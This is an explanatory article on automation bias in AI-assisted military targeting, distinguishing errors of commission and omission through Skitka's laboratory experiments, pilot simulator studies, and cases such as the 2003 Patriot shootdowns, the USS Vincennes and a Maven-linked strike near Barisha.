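# Errors of commission and omission in AI-assisted targeting, and which of them human review can catch

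## What are errors of commission and omission in targeting?

Errors of commission and omission are two kinds of mistake that people make when they rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. An error of commission is acting on something wrong that the machine shows, and an error of omission is failing to notice something because the machine showed nothing. Psychologists first described these errors in studies using simulated cockpits. They matter in war because software now finds and labels many of the vehicles, buildings and people that soldiers then decide whether to attack.

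Two invented examples show the difference. In the first, an operator is watching drone video in which software has boxed a long vehicle and labelled it "missile launcher". The vehicle is a bus. Anyone who enlarged the picture would see the row of windows, but the operator reads the label and approves the strike, and the passengers die. In the second, the software has correctly boxed a launcher but has not marked a family walking along a wall about twenty metres away. The family is in plain view for several seconds, but the operator is studying the launcher and never looks at that corner of the screen. The missile destroys the launcher and kills the family.

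The first operator made an error of commission and the second an error of omission, although both approved an attack.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Both are errors of automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who did much of the early research, defined this bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". In other words, people use the machine's output as a mental shortcut instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, still uses this as its formal definition. A cue is anything the machine shows to guide a person's attention or action, such as a highlighted vehicle, a label, a warning or a recommendation.

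In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka defined an omission error as overlooking a problem that the aid also did not detect. She defined a commission error as following a directive or warning, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls the first kind weak automation bias and the second kind strong. The operator who never enlarges the picture of the bus shows the weak form. One who enlarges it, sees the windows and approves anyway, reasoning that the software is usually right, shows the strong form. Omission errors can also take the strong form. For example, an operator glimpses figures by the wall, sees that the software has not marked them, and decides that they must be shadows.

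The best-known military case is an error of commission. On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. They could have overridden the classification but accepted it, and the aircraft's two crew members died (Coco, 2023, *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the Patriot as its example of commission and drivers who rely on automated driving features as its example of omission.

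Both errors also occur with newer systems and outside war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users who overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and users who act on its incorrect advice. It finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis.

Writers also often use the word "complacency" to mean watching a machine less closely than one should because one assumes that it works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) noted that researchers had typically considered complacency and automation bias separately. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that the word implies the operator is at fault. In their study of software that prompts clinicians to look at suspicious areas on breast X-rays, automation bias could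 appear alongside a reported mistrust of the tool. "Omission error" is the safer term because it describes what the person failed to see without assuming why.

### From detection to attack

Both operators in the invented scenes use a decision-support system, software that finds, labels, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the decision to attack to a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates them. A prominent decision-support system is the US military's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in live satellite or drone video, marking each with a yellow box on the user's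 screen. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. A user can then select a detected target, compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects, all in one interface. The person's main contribution is approval review, the step at which someone accepts or rejects a nominated target. A nominated target is any person, vehicle or building that the system or its database puts forward for attack. The software has already selected and labelled the object before approval review begins.

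Military procedure surrounds this step with other checks. For targets that come up during an operation, Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places positive identification well before anyone fires, in the "fix" step of the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. Militaries also keep a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. According to another comment on the same doctrine, a listing may rest on policy as well as law, so an attack on a listed place is not always unlawful. The list gives the person at the screen another source of cues, but if a school is missing from it, no warning appears, as with the missing box around the family.

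How much the person does at the approval step varies. Coco distinguishes a "human in the loop", who must validate the target before an attack can begin, from a "human on the loop", whose system attacks unless the person intervenes. Even a human in the loop can have little to do. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes trials of the software behind Maven in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Parts of the process can be so automated that once a person approves the target, the software connects the sensor to the weapon.

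### The machine's error and the person's error

Software makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is a cue where there is nothing to cue, like the launcher label on the bus. A miss is the lack of a cue where there was something to cue, like the unmarked family. Neither is a human error in itself, but a false alarm creates an opportunity for a commission error, and a miss creates one for an omission error.

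Skitka's first study was designed to separate the aid's failures from human errors. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that told them when an event needed a response. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The gauges and the map were always right, and the students with the aid knew that. Skitka called the twelve failures "opportunities" because the students could still check the instruments and respond correctly. She counted human error by how they responded. On average, they obeyed about four of the six wrong instructions and missed between two and three of the six events without a prompt.

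The possible combinations fit in a small table. It assumes that other information was available which would have exposed the machine's error.

| What the machine does | The person goes along with it | The person departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct cue | Correct response | Rejects good advice |
| Gives a false alarm | Commission error | Catches the false alarm |
| Misses something | Omission error | Finds it by unprompted search |
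| Correctly gives no cue | Correct response | Searches and finds nothing, or raises a false alarm of their own |

Unprompted search means looking for relevant facts that no cue has pointed to. It is the only entry in the right-hand column that requires the person to find something without being told where it is, and this accounts for much of the difficulty of human review.

The machine's part in an omission error is also harder to prove than its part in a commission error. A commission error requires a wrong cue from the machine, but people overlook things with or without software. Skitka therefore gave the other half of her students no aid. They overlooked almost none of the same six events, so the lapses in the aided group had something to do with the aid. Investigators of a real strike have no such comparison group. They may establish that the family was visible and that the software did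 not mark them, but they can only infer whether this operator would have seen them on a plain video feed.

Designers can shift the balance between false alarms and misses. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) explains that automated target recognition for sea mines uses a liberal threshold, flagging doubtful objects to reduce the risk of missing a mine, which produces more false alarms. Operators of such a system have more chances to make commission errors and fewer to make omission errors, but only for mines. Similarly, a missile launcher detector tuned to miss hardly any launchers will still put no box around a family if nobody built it to look for people. From an engineer's point of view the detector has not malfunctioned, but the operator sees nothing marked where the family is, just as with a miss.

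### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, named the two ways people go along with a machine. Compliance is acting when the machine gives a cue, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it gives none. Alberdi and colleagues connect his terms to Skitka's, saying that undue compliance leads to errors of commission and undue reliance to errors of omission. They add that, in an error of omission, the person must hold back because of the machine, not merely happen to do nothing when it gives no cue.

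Compliance and reliance are patterns of behaviour that an observer can record, and neither implies a particular state of mind. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* therefore prefers these terms to trust, complacency and automation bias, which an observer has to infer. Neither behaviour is wrong in itself. Soldiers are using the system as its designers intended when they comply by attacking a correctly labelled launcher, or rely by leaving an empty field alone because the software shows nothing there.

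In Meyer's account, a person complies on one occasion and relies on another, but in targeting the two happen together. The operator in the launcher scene correctly complied with the box and, in the same few seconds, mistakenly relied on the absence of any mark near the wall. Being right about the launcher did not protect the operator from being wrong about who else was there. Meyer describes reliance as taking no action, which here has to mean taking no action about the family, since the operator did act on the launcher.

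### Four hard cases

Suppose the screen in the launcher scene had shown "0 civilians", and the operator attacks and the family dies, as before. The outcome is the same as with a blank screen, but this is a commission error because the operator acted on a false cue without looking at the video that contradicted it. The label is open to argument, since reliance, in Alberdi and colleagues' account of Meyer, covers a system that indicates that things are OK, and a displayed zero does much the same. But unlike a blank screen, the zero gives a reviewer a definite statement to test against the video, and this difference matters more than the similarity when the question is which errors review can catch. A designer can therefore turn an opportunity for omission into one for commission by choosing what the software prints when it detects nobody.

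Suppose the software works properly, marking the family and displaying a warning, but the operator attacks anyway. This is neither an error of commission nor an error of omission, because the cue was correct and the operator saw it. If the operator disbelieved the warning, the mistake is closer to algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) treats as the counterpart of automation bias in military decision support. If the operator believed the warning, they may have decided that destroying the launcher was worth the deaths. That decision raises legal and moral questions, but the software's output did not mislead the operator.

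Sometimes the available sources contain no evidence of civilians. If the family is in a cellar beneath the launcher, where no sensor has detected them and no file mentions them, the software shows no sign of them, the operator doesn't notice them, and the strike kills them. This is an information failure rather than automation bias, because checking the available sources more carefully would have changed nothing. Someone may still be to blame, perhaps whoever decided that an hour of surveillance was enough. Jovchevski and colleagues include contrary evidence in their concept of automation bias. In their example, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may be biased, while a pilot who does the same with no contrary evidence available is not.

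It is hard to decide when contradictory evidence counts as available. Jovchevski and colleagues require that a person trained for the role could recognise it as contradictory with reasonable effort. They therefore exclude the approvals that Israeli analysts reportedly gave to targets from Lavender, a system that generated lists of people to attack, insofar as the analysts had only seconds for each target and could not reasonably have verified anything. They call those killings wrongful use of the system. This seems right in extreme cases, but applied strictly it would leave almost nothing to count as automation bias, because researchers, including Jovchevski and colleagues, list time pressure and workload among the conditions that make the bias more likely. There is no sharp line between an operator who skips a five-second look at the video on a busy day, which is automation bias, and one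 who has five seconds for a ten-minute check, which is not. The Patriot operators, who had one minute, fall somewhere between the two, though they had at least one accessible reason for doubt because, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, they had observed that some of the system's displays were incorrect.

The last case is an omission error that harms the operator's own side rather than civilians. A hostile vehicle drives under a camera, but the software does not flag it, the operator does not see it, and nobody attacks it. An hour later, it fires on the operator's side. Alberdi and colleagues open their paper with a similar example, in which a radar tool fails to highlight one target and even an experienced operator may overlook it, though he would have found it without the tool.

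### Why an omission can end in an attack

The unflagged vehicle fits the everyday sense of "omission" as not doing something, which causes most of the confusion about the term. Some definitions encourage this confusion. Kahn and colleagues, for example, describe an error of omission as one in which a human "fails to take action because the automation did not alert them". That wording causes no problem in a cockpit or a car, where someone who fails to notice a problem also fails to act on it. A pilot who does not notice a drift in altitude does not correct it.

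In targeting, an operator can make an error of omission while acting on something else, by missing the information that should have stopped or delayed the attack. Coco describes a case like the launcher example in legal terms: the target is lawful, but the machine has not detected the civilians nearby, so nobody counts them when weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The omission is complete when the attack is approved, before the weapon is deliberately released.

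From early on, Skitka treated an omission error as a failure to notice. When the aid gave no prompt, she recorded an omission error only if the participant did not respond at all. Pressing the wrong button was a mistake, but the participant had evidently noticed something was happening, so Skitka did not count it as an omission error.

A person can also make an error of commission by doing nothing. In another of Coco's examples, a drone identifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle and begins its attack, and a human on the loop, given the chance to override, lets it continue. The operator accepted a wrong cue, so if other information contradicted it, the error is one of commission. What the screen showed about the people who died is therefore a better guide to the type of error than whether someone pressed a button. A wrong label or number suggests commission, while the absence of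 any information about them suggests omission. A single strike can involve both, as when the software mislabels a building and also leaves the people in its courtyard unmarked.

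## How often do people make each error when a machine helps them?

When the aid failed in Skitka's first experiment, students followed 65% of its wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events it did not announce. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The aid failed on only 12 of 100 events, so the average aided student made about six of these errors in the session. These rates come from one simple task and one aid. Experiments with professional pilots and air-traffic displays have mostly produced the same pattern, but with different rates.

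### Students with an imperfect aid

The task was unlikely to confuse the students. Each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. While tracking the target, they had to press one button whenever a gauge entered its red zone, a different one when three gauges did so together, and another when their aircraft passed a marker on the map. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. The aid's messages appeared in a corner of the screen, and students could check them just by looking at another part of it. In a questionnaire afterwards, all the aided students remembered that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

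| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions to obey |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one of the aided students made commission errors by obeying at least one of the six wrong instructions. Students who obeyed all six made up 23.1% of the group, and another 23.1% obeyed five.

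The aided students noticed 59% of the unannounced events, although the discussion in Skitka's report gives 65%. Her average of 2.44 misses leaves 3.56 events noticed out of six, which is 59%. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, take the same figure from the 1999 journal article on the experiment. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news account of that article, gives the matching miss rate of 41%. The 59% also fits the aided group's overall score of 88.67 correct responses, the sum of 83.03 for ordinary events, 3.56 for unannounced events and 2.08 for events with a wrong instruction. The 65% probably came from the other result, because the students responded incorrectly to 3.92 of the six events with a wrong instruction, or 65%.

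These students obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though on average they underrated its reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Students who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (Skitka states the opposite in one place when summarizing these correlations, but her table shows them in this direction.)

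The aid improved performance overall. Students who had it gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and lost about six on the 12 where it failed, which put them five ahead of students without it. Each failure therefore lost them much more than each success gained them. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about one event in five and students behaved the same way. The five-point lead may be a slight underestimate, because the unaided group's total adds up only if it credits them with correct responses on all six events where the aided group received wrong instructions, and they responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 events where the aid was right.

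A total like this gives every event equal weight. That is reasonable for gauges in a laboratory but less so in targeting, where labelling several launchers correctly does not make up for failing to see one family.

The aided students tracked no more accurately than the other group and found the session just as difficult, so concentrating on flying does not seem to explain why they missed events.

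### Why only omission errors have an unaided baseline

Both groups faced the same six unannounced events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed 0.18, so Skitka could attribute the difference of 2.26 misses per student to the aid.

She could not make this comparison for commission errors, because a student without an aid has no instruction to obey. The average of 3.92 shows how often people followed bad advice, but not how many wrong responses they would have made without it. They would probably have made very few in this task, since the gauges were accurate and easy to read. That assumption would be much less safe for an operator looking at blurred drone video, who might mistake a bus for a launcher even if the machine hadn't labeled it.

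An experimenter can avoid the problem by counting a wrong action that people could also take without the aid. French and Lindsay describe a small 1992 experiment in which Mosier and two colleagues did this with flight crews in a NASA simulator. A checklist that sensed the aircraft's state suggested shutting down the first engine because of fire damage, although the ordinary engine instruments showed more damage to the second. Three-quarters of the crews with this checklist shut down the first engine, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist.

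The paper-checklist crews provide the baseline that the student experiment lacked. If a quarter of crews would have chosen the wrong engine anyway, the automatic checklist accounts for about two-thirds of the errors among the crews that used it. That proportion is only approximate because there were so few crews, but it suggests that a machine's advice doesn't cause every wrong decision that agrees with it.

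### Professional pilots

Pilots acted on a false fire warning in a simulator, even though they have training and experience that the students lacked and routinely check one instrument against another. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the experimenters programmed the alerting system to announce a nonexistent engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators that would show a real fire.

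The pilots shut down the engine even though they knew the right procedure. In a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers contradict the defence that shutting it down was cautious because ignoring a real fire could be far worse than losing one engine unnecessarily.

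Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, in scenarios where they could make both errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator interviewed about a mistaken strike may likewise honestly recall seeing confirming evidence, but may never have looked for it, or may have looked and found none. A recording of what was on the screen is therefore safer evidence than an interview.

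"Virtually all" of the pilots made a commission error in response to the fire warning, compared with 65% of the students. This doesn't show that pilots are more prone to these errors, because a fire warning calls for more urgent action than a message about a gauge in a student exercise. The result does show that trained people with a professional reason to care also make commission errors.

### What a second person and training changed

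Skitka's second experiment tested whether adding a second person, changing the training or putting a reminder on the screen would keep people from missing events or accepting bad instructions. She had 48 students work alone and another 96 work in 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while doing two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

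All the crews got the same warning about the aid as in the first experiment, but the rest of the training came in three versions. Students learned in one version that they could check the aid's instructions, and in another that they must. In the most thorough version, they learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid both by verifying every instruction and watching the gauges even when the aid announced nothing. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

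Training that explained the errors reduced commission errors, but the reminder and the second person had no detectable effect on them. Students who received this training obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check. Students told that they must check averaged 3.31, but the difference from 3.84 was not statistically significant. None of the remedies had a detectable effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the crews. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reach the same conclusions in their journal article on crews.

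Commission errors fell, but students who had just been told about the mistake and how to avoid it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The group with ordinary training averaged 3.84 commission errors, very close to the 3.92 in the first experiment, which suggests that the commission rate was not a fluke of one group of students.

The evidence that adding a second person failed to reduce omission errors is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence for the other failure. Suppose each member of a pair missed 41% of the unannounced events, as the aided students did in the first experiment. If the two watched independently, they would both miss only about 17% of the events. A gap that large would almost certainly have shown up with 48 crews of each kind, so the co-pilots were not watching independently. However, they had arithmetic to finish and shared a screen and an aid with the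 pilot. A second reviewer who had no other work, or who looked at the scene before seeing the machine's output, might do better.

The usual summary overstates the evidence that training leaves omission errors unchanged. Training cut commission errors by about a third. The same proportional cut in omission errors would have been only about 0.6 of an event, because students made fewer of them to begin with. With 32 crews in each training group and the wide variation between crews that Skitka reports, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. It gives no reason to expect a briefing to fix omission errors, but it does not show that training cannot reduce them.

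NASA ran a parallel experiment with two-person crews of professional pilots. According to Skitka, the crews still made these errors. The experiment included no pilots working alone, so it does not show whether a second pilot prevents any of them.

Another possible remedy is to hold people accountable for their performance. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots in their experiment were, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had done, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they went back over the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable. A commander who tells operators they will answer for mistakes may therefore not make them more careful.

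### How well the results hold up

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, found no support for the prediction that people would be less alert and worse at detecting problems with computer help than without it. This earlier experiment measured detection, so it bears mainly on omission. It suggests that some combinations of task and aid do not make people less vigilant, which is a reason not to treat the gap between 41% and 3% as a general law.

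A more recent air-traffic experiment had results closer to Skitka's. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, asked people to detect aircraft on course to come too close to each other, with and without an aid. People with the aid were more accurate than unaided people when it was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The unaided group is a baseline here for bad advice of any kind, because people working alone can also misjudge whether two aircraft are in conflict. The result supports both findings of the student experiment, that an aid that is usually right helps overall and that people make more errors with it when it fails.

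*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) is the broadest recent survey of the evidence, covering 35 experimental studies published since 2015 with 19,774 participants. It also summarises two earlier reviews of older kinds of computer aid. Goddard and colleagues (2012) concluded that experience may reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it, which fits the results with pilots. They also concluded that workload and time pressure make it worse. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. In their account, the harder it is to check whether the automation is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it when they should not.

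The difficulty of checking the aid matters most when applying the student figures to targeting. Skitka's students could check it at a glance against instruments they knew were perfect. An operator who doubts a label on a building may have to compare old satellite images, live video and a database, any of which could be wrong. If Lyell and Coiera are right, that operator should be more likely to accept a bad cue than the students were. On the other hand, the students were earning course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Neither 65% nor 41% is a sound estimate for a real targeting system, and the later experiments with soldiers are closer to the task.

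Romeo and Conti also examined whether AI systems that explain their outputs reduce the bias. Explanations often failed to improve people's decisions, and both very technical and very simple ones could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into verification worked better against wrong recommendations. That agrees with the crew experiment, where training reduced only commission errors. Explanations accompany something the system has displayed, so they may help an operator question a wrong label, but they cannot help with a person or vehicle that the software has not marked.

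## Why do operators act on a wrong cue?

In laboratory studies, people seem to act on a wrong cue mostly because they never take in the evidence against it, rather than because they weigh that evidence and trust the machine anyway. The military cases fit this pattern less neatly. Some crews did check the cue, but in a way that could hardly have shown it was wrong, and one crew misread correct information under stress.

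The operator who approved the strike on the bus labelled "missile launcher" could have erred in at least four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Why the operator approves the strike | Would showing the bus's windows more clearly help? |
|---|---|
| Reads the label and never checks the picture | Yes, if the windows appear where the operator is already looking |
| Sees the windows but gives them less weight than the label | Not much. The operator needs a reason to trust the picture more, such as the software's record of mistakes |
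| Looks at the windows without taking them in | Only if the operator has to use them, for example by stating what kind of vehicle it is |
| Prefers attacking to waiting | Not while any doubt remains. Making it cheaper to wait would do more |

The four can look the same from the outside. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in "a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" That officer may have skipped the pictures, glanced at them without seeing much, or looked at them but trusted the software over what they saw.

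### Skitka's scenarios

The last three studies in Skitka's NASA report tried to separate these explanations. She described to students an emergency in which a computer and ordinary gauges disagreed, and made sure they understood what each source indicated. She then told them how often each source was right, varying these figures from one choice to the next. Since students could not overlook the gauges or misjudge their reliability, they would be discounting the gauges if they still favoured the computer.

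Skitka asked seventy students to imagine flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, but the gauges showed that the first engine was normal and the second was failing. She modelled the scenario on a 1992 simulator experiment in which most crews with an automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine. Each student chose which source to follow in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied how often each source was right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time, though she gives the top figure as 99% in places) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01, so the students had no general preference for either source. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

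Few individual students scored near zero, however. Their averages clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some people favour computers and others favour gauges. But the clusters may only reflect how students broke ties, because the two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who followed the better source in the other twelve would score exactly +0.33 by always choosing the computer in a tie, or −0.33 by always choosing the gauges.

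The other two scenarios could show whether people simply prefer doing something to doing nothing, which the aeroplane scenario could not because both of its sources called for action. Sixty-nine students imagined driving home late at night when one source reported engine trouble and the other reported none. Another 61 imagined supervising a nuclear power plant, where one source called for an emergency shutdown and the other showed nothing wrong. The computer raised the alarm for half the students in each group, and the gauges raised it for the other half.

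Again, students showed no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the nuclear plant. But they tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. At the plant, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so students followed the alarm in nearly 70% of their choices in both cases. In the car scenario, the signal to act influenced students' choices in five of the six combinations where one source was more reliable than the other.

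Skitka calls this an action bias. But stopping a car and shutting down a reactor are also the cautious choices, so the students may have been trying to avoid the worst outcome. Consistent with that, they leaned more strongly towards shutting down the reactor when a failure to act might release radioactivity, and did not lean towards stopping the car when the driver was in a dangerous neighbourhood. This limits how far the finding applies to targeting. A crew who believe that a missile is heading for them may see firing as the cautious choice, but an analyst looking at a parked vehicle has no such reason to attack.

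### Which explanations survive

Of the possible explanations, discounting contrary evidence has the least support. Unlike the 1992 crews, students given the same conflict in words did not favour the computer. The two groups differed in many ways, but Skitka introduced one difference deliberately by showing the students the gauge readings. She concluded that people who make commission errors fail to look for other evidence before acting, and that both commission and omission errors result from reduced vigilance. She found this encouraging because designers can show people evidence much more easily than they can change how people weigh it.

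Her results do not quite establish that people fail to look. Students in her simulator could also have made errors because they looked without taking anything in, and she ruled out both failures at once by telling students what the gauges showed and then questioning them about it. The difference matters for the design of targeting screens, because placing the live video next to the label would help an operator who never looks but might not help one who looks and doesn't register what is there. An experiment that recorded where people looked could begin to separate the two explanations. Her earlier finding that the word "Verify" made no detectable difference to commission errors is compatible with both, since the reminder neither showed students the evidence nor made them use it.

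The preference for action may explain why some of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, but it does not explain the errors of the 1992 crews, who had to shut down one engine or the other.

Discounting may also be more common outside the laboratory than these scenarios suggest. The students knew exactly how reliable each source was, but an operator has to guess. An operator who overrates the software will give too little weight to the other sources.

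Even an operator who weighs the evidence perfectly will make some commission errors. Suppose software tells launchers from buses correctly 90% of the time, the operator, watching the video, is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 26% of the vehicles, and the software will be right in 69% of those disagreements. Following the software is therefore the better choice, but it will be wrong in the other 31%. Skitka's students had to choose one source or the other, but an operator can often wait or take another look. A 31% chance of error is a good reason to do so when the vehicle may be a bus full of people.

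### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put such incidents at 18% of Patriot's engagements. That figure fits a total of two aircraft and the eight, possibly nine, Iraqi missiles that Patriot shot down according to MIT Technology Review.

The best public account of the first case, the British Tornado, is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Tornado,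 which was descending to land, had met the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria covered models from all over the world, and the Board considered them far too broad for a war against Iraq.

Little of the information that might have corrected the label reached the battery's crew. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded its codes for the simpler unencrypted mode, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute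 to decide.

The crew checked the label by looking for an IFF reply, but this check could add very little. Although a reply would have saved the aircraft, Patriot's classification already took the lack of one into account.

The crew could have waited. The Board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. In this case the preference for acting over waiting came from doctrine as much as from the crew. Fear probably also strengthened it,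 as in the nuclear scenario, because the crew believed they were the missile's target.

According to the British account, the crew had very little information that contradicted the cue. The radar symbol and the failed query agreed, and the system's earlier wrong displays did not point to this aircraft. The most famous military example of a commission error is therefore a borderline one. More evidence would probably have helped, because the Board thought a better view of the wider operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

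Whether the second shootdown, of a US Navy fighter, was a commission error depends on how much the Patriot crew decided. According to Kahn and colleagues, a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track in some of the 2003 incidents, but in its automatic mode Patriot fires unless someone stops it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that crews had operated the system largely automatically. It thought soldiers should have had a greater part in choosing targets and criticised the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, as SpaceNews reported. If information that the crew could have examined in time conflicted with the fighter's label, then approving the engagement or letting it proceed was a commission error. If they had no such information, or no time to use it, the failure lay with the system and the people who set it up.

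### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. But the crew reported that it was military and descending.

Kahn and colleagues write only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", which is different from seeing it and deciding that the computer was wrong. The case may therefore not be the reverse of the Patriot case, where soldiers accepted bad advice, even though the Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgement than the Army did. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

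This looks most like the third explanation in the table, looking without taking in, except that the information people failed to take in came from the machine. It was not a commission error of automation bias, because the machine gave no wrong cue, and it was not clearly algorithm aversion. It also limits the remedy suggested by Skitka's scenarios, since the correct altitude and identity were already in the system.

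Like Patriot, Navy doctrine treated silence as a sign of danger. A 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warned sailors that IFF equipment might not be working and told them to get more aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound near the Syrian village of Barisha where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. According to Shabibi, the vehicle was a van carrying three men. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat,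 says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The attack killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right hand. Maven's part in the raid became public only this year, in Manson's book.

The US military maintains that the men were combatants. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) draws on a 2020 military assessment that NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. According to the assessment, the van passed an intersection where US forces had just engaged fighters, turned towards the compound, and kept going after an aircraft fired warning shots. The operation's commander said the van "displayed hostile intent".

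The warning shots landed only 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van. The road was unlit, and NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour the driver had two or three seconds to react. As with the Tornado, those who fired took the lack of a response as a sign of an enemy, although the people they fired on had little or no chance to respond.

If the men were civilians, this was a grave mistake, but from what is known it is hard to call it a commission error. Maven reportedly detected a vehicle, and there was a vehicle. Neither Shabibi nor NPR describes the software labelling this van as hostile. People seem to have judged it hostile from its route and its failure to stop. The software did detect a van that people had missed, which gave the commander an opportunity to attack it. If the screen showed only a box reading "vehicle", the cue was correct. If it marked the van as a threat and the men were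 labourers, the cue was a false alarm.

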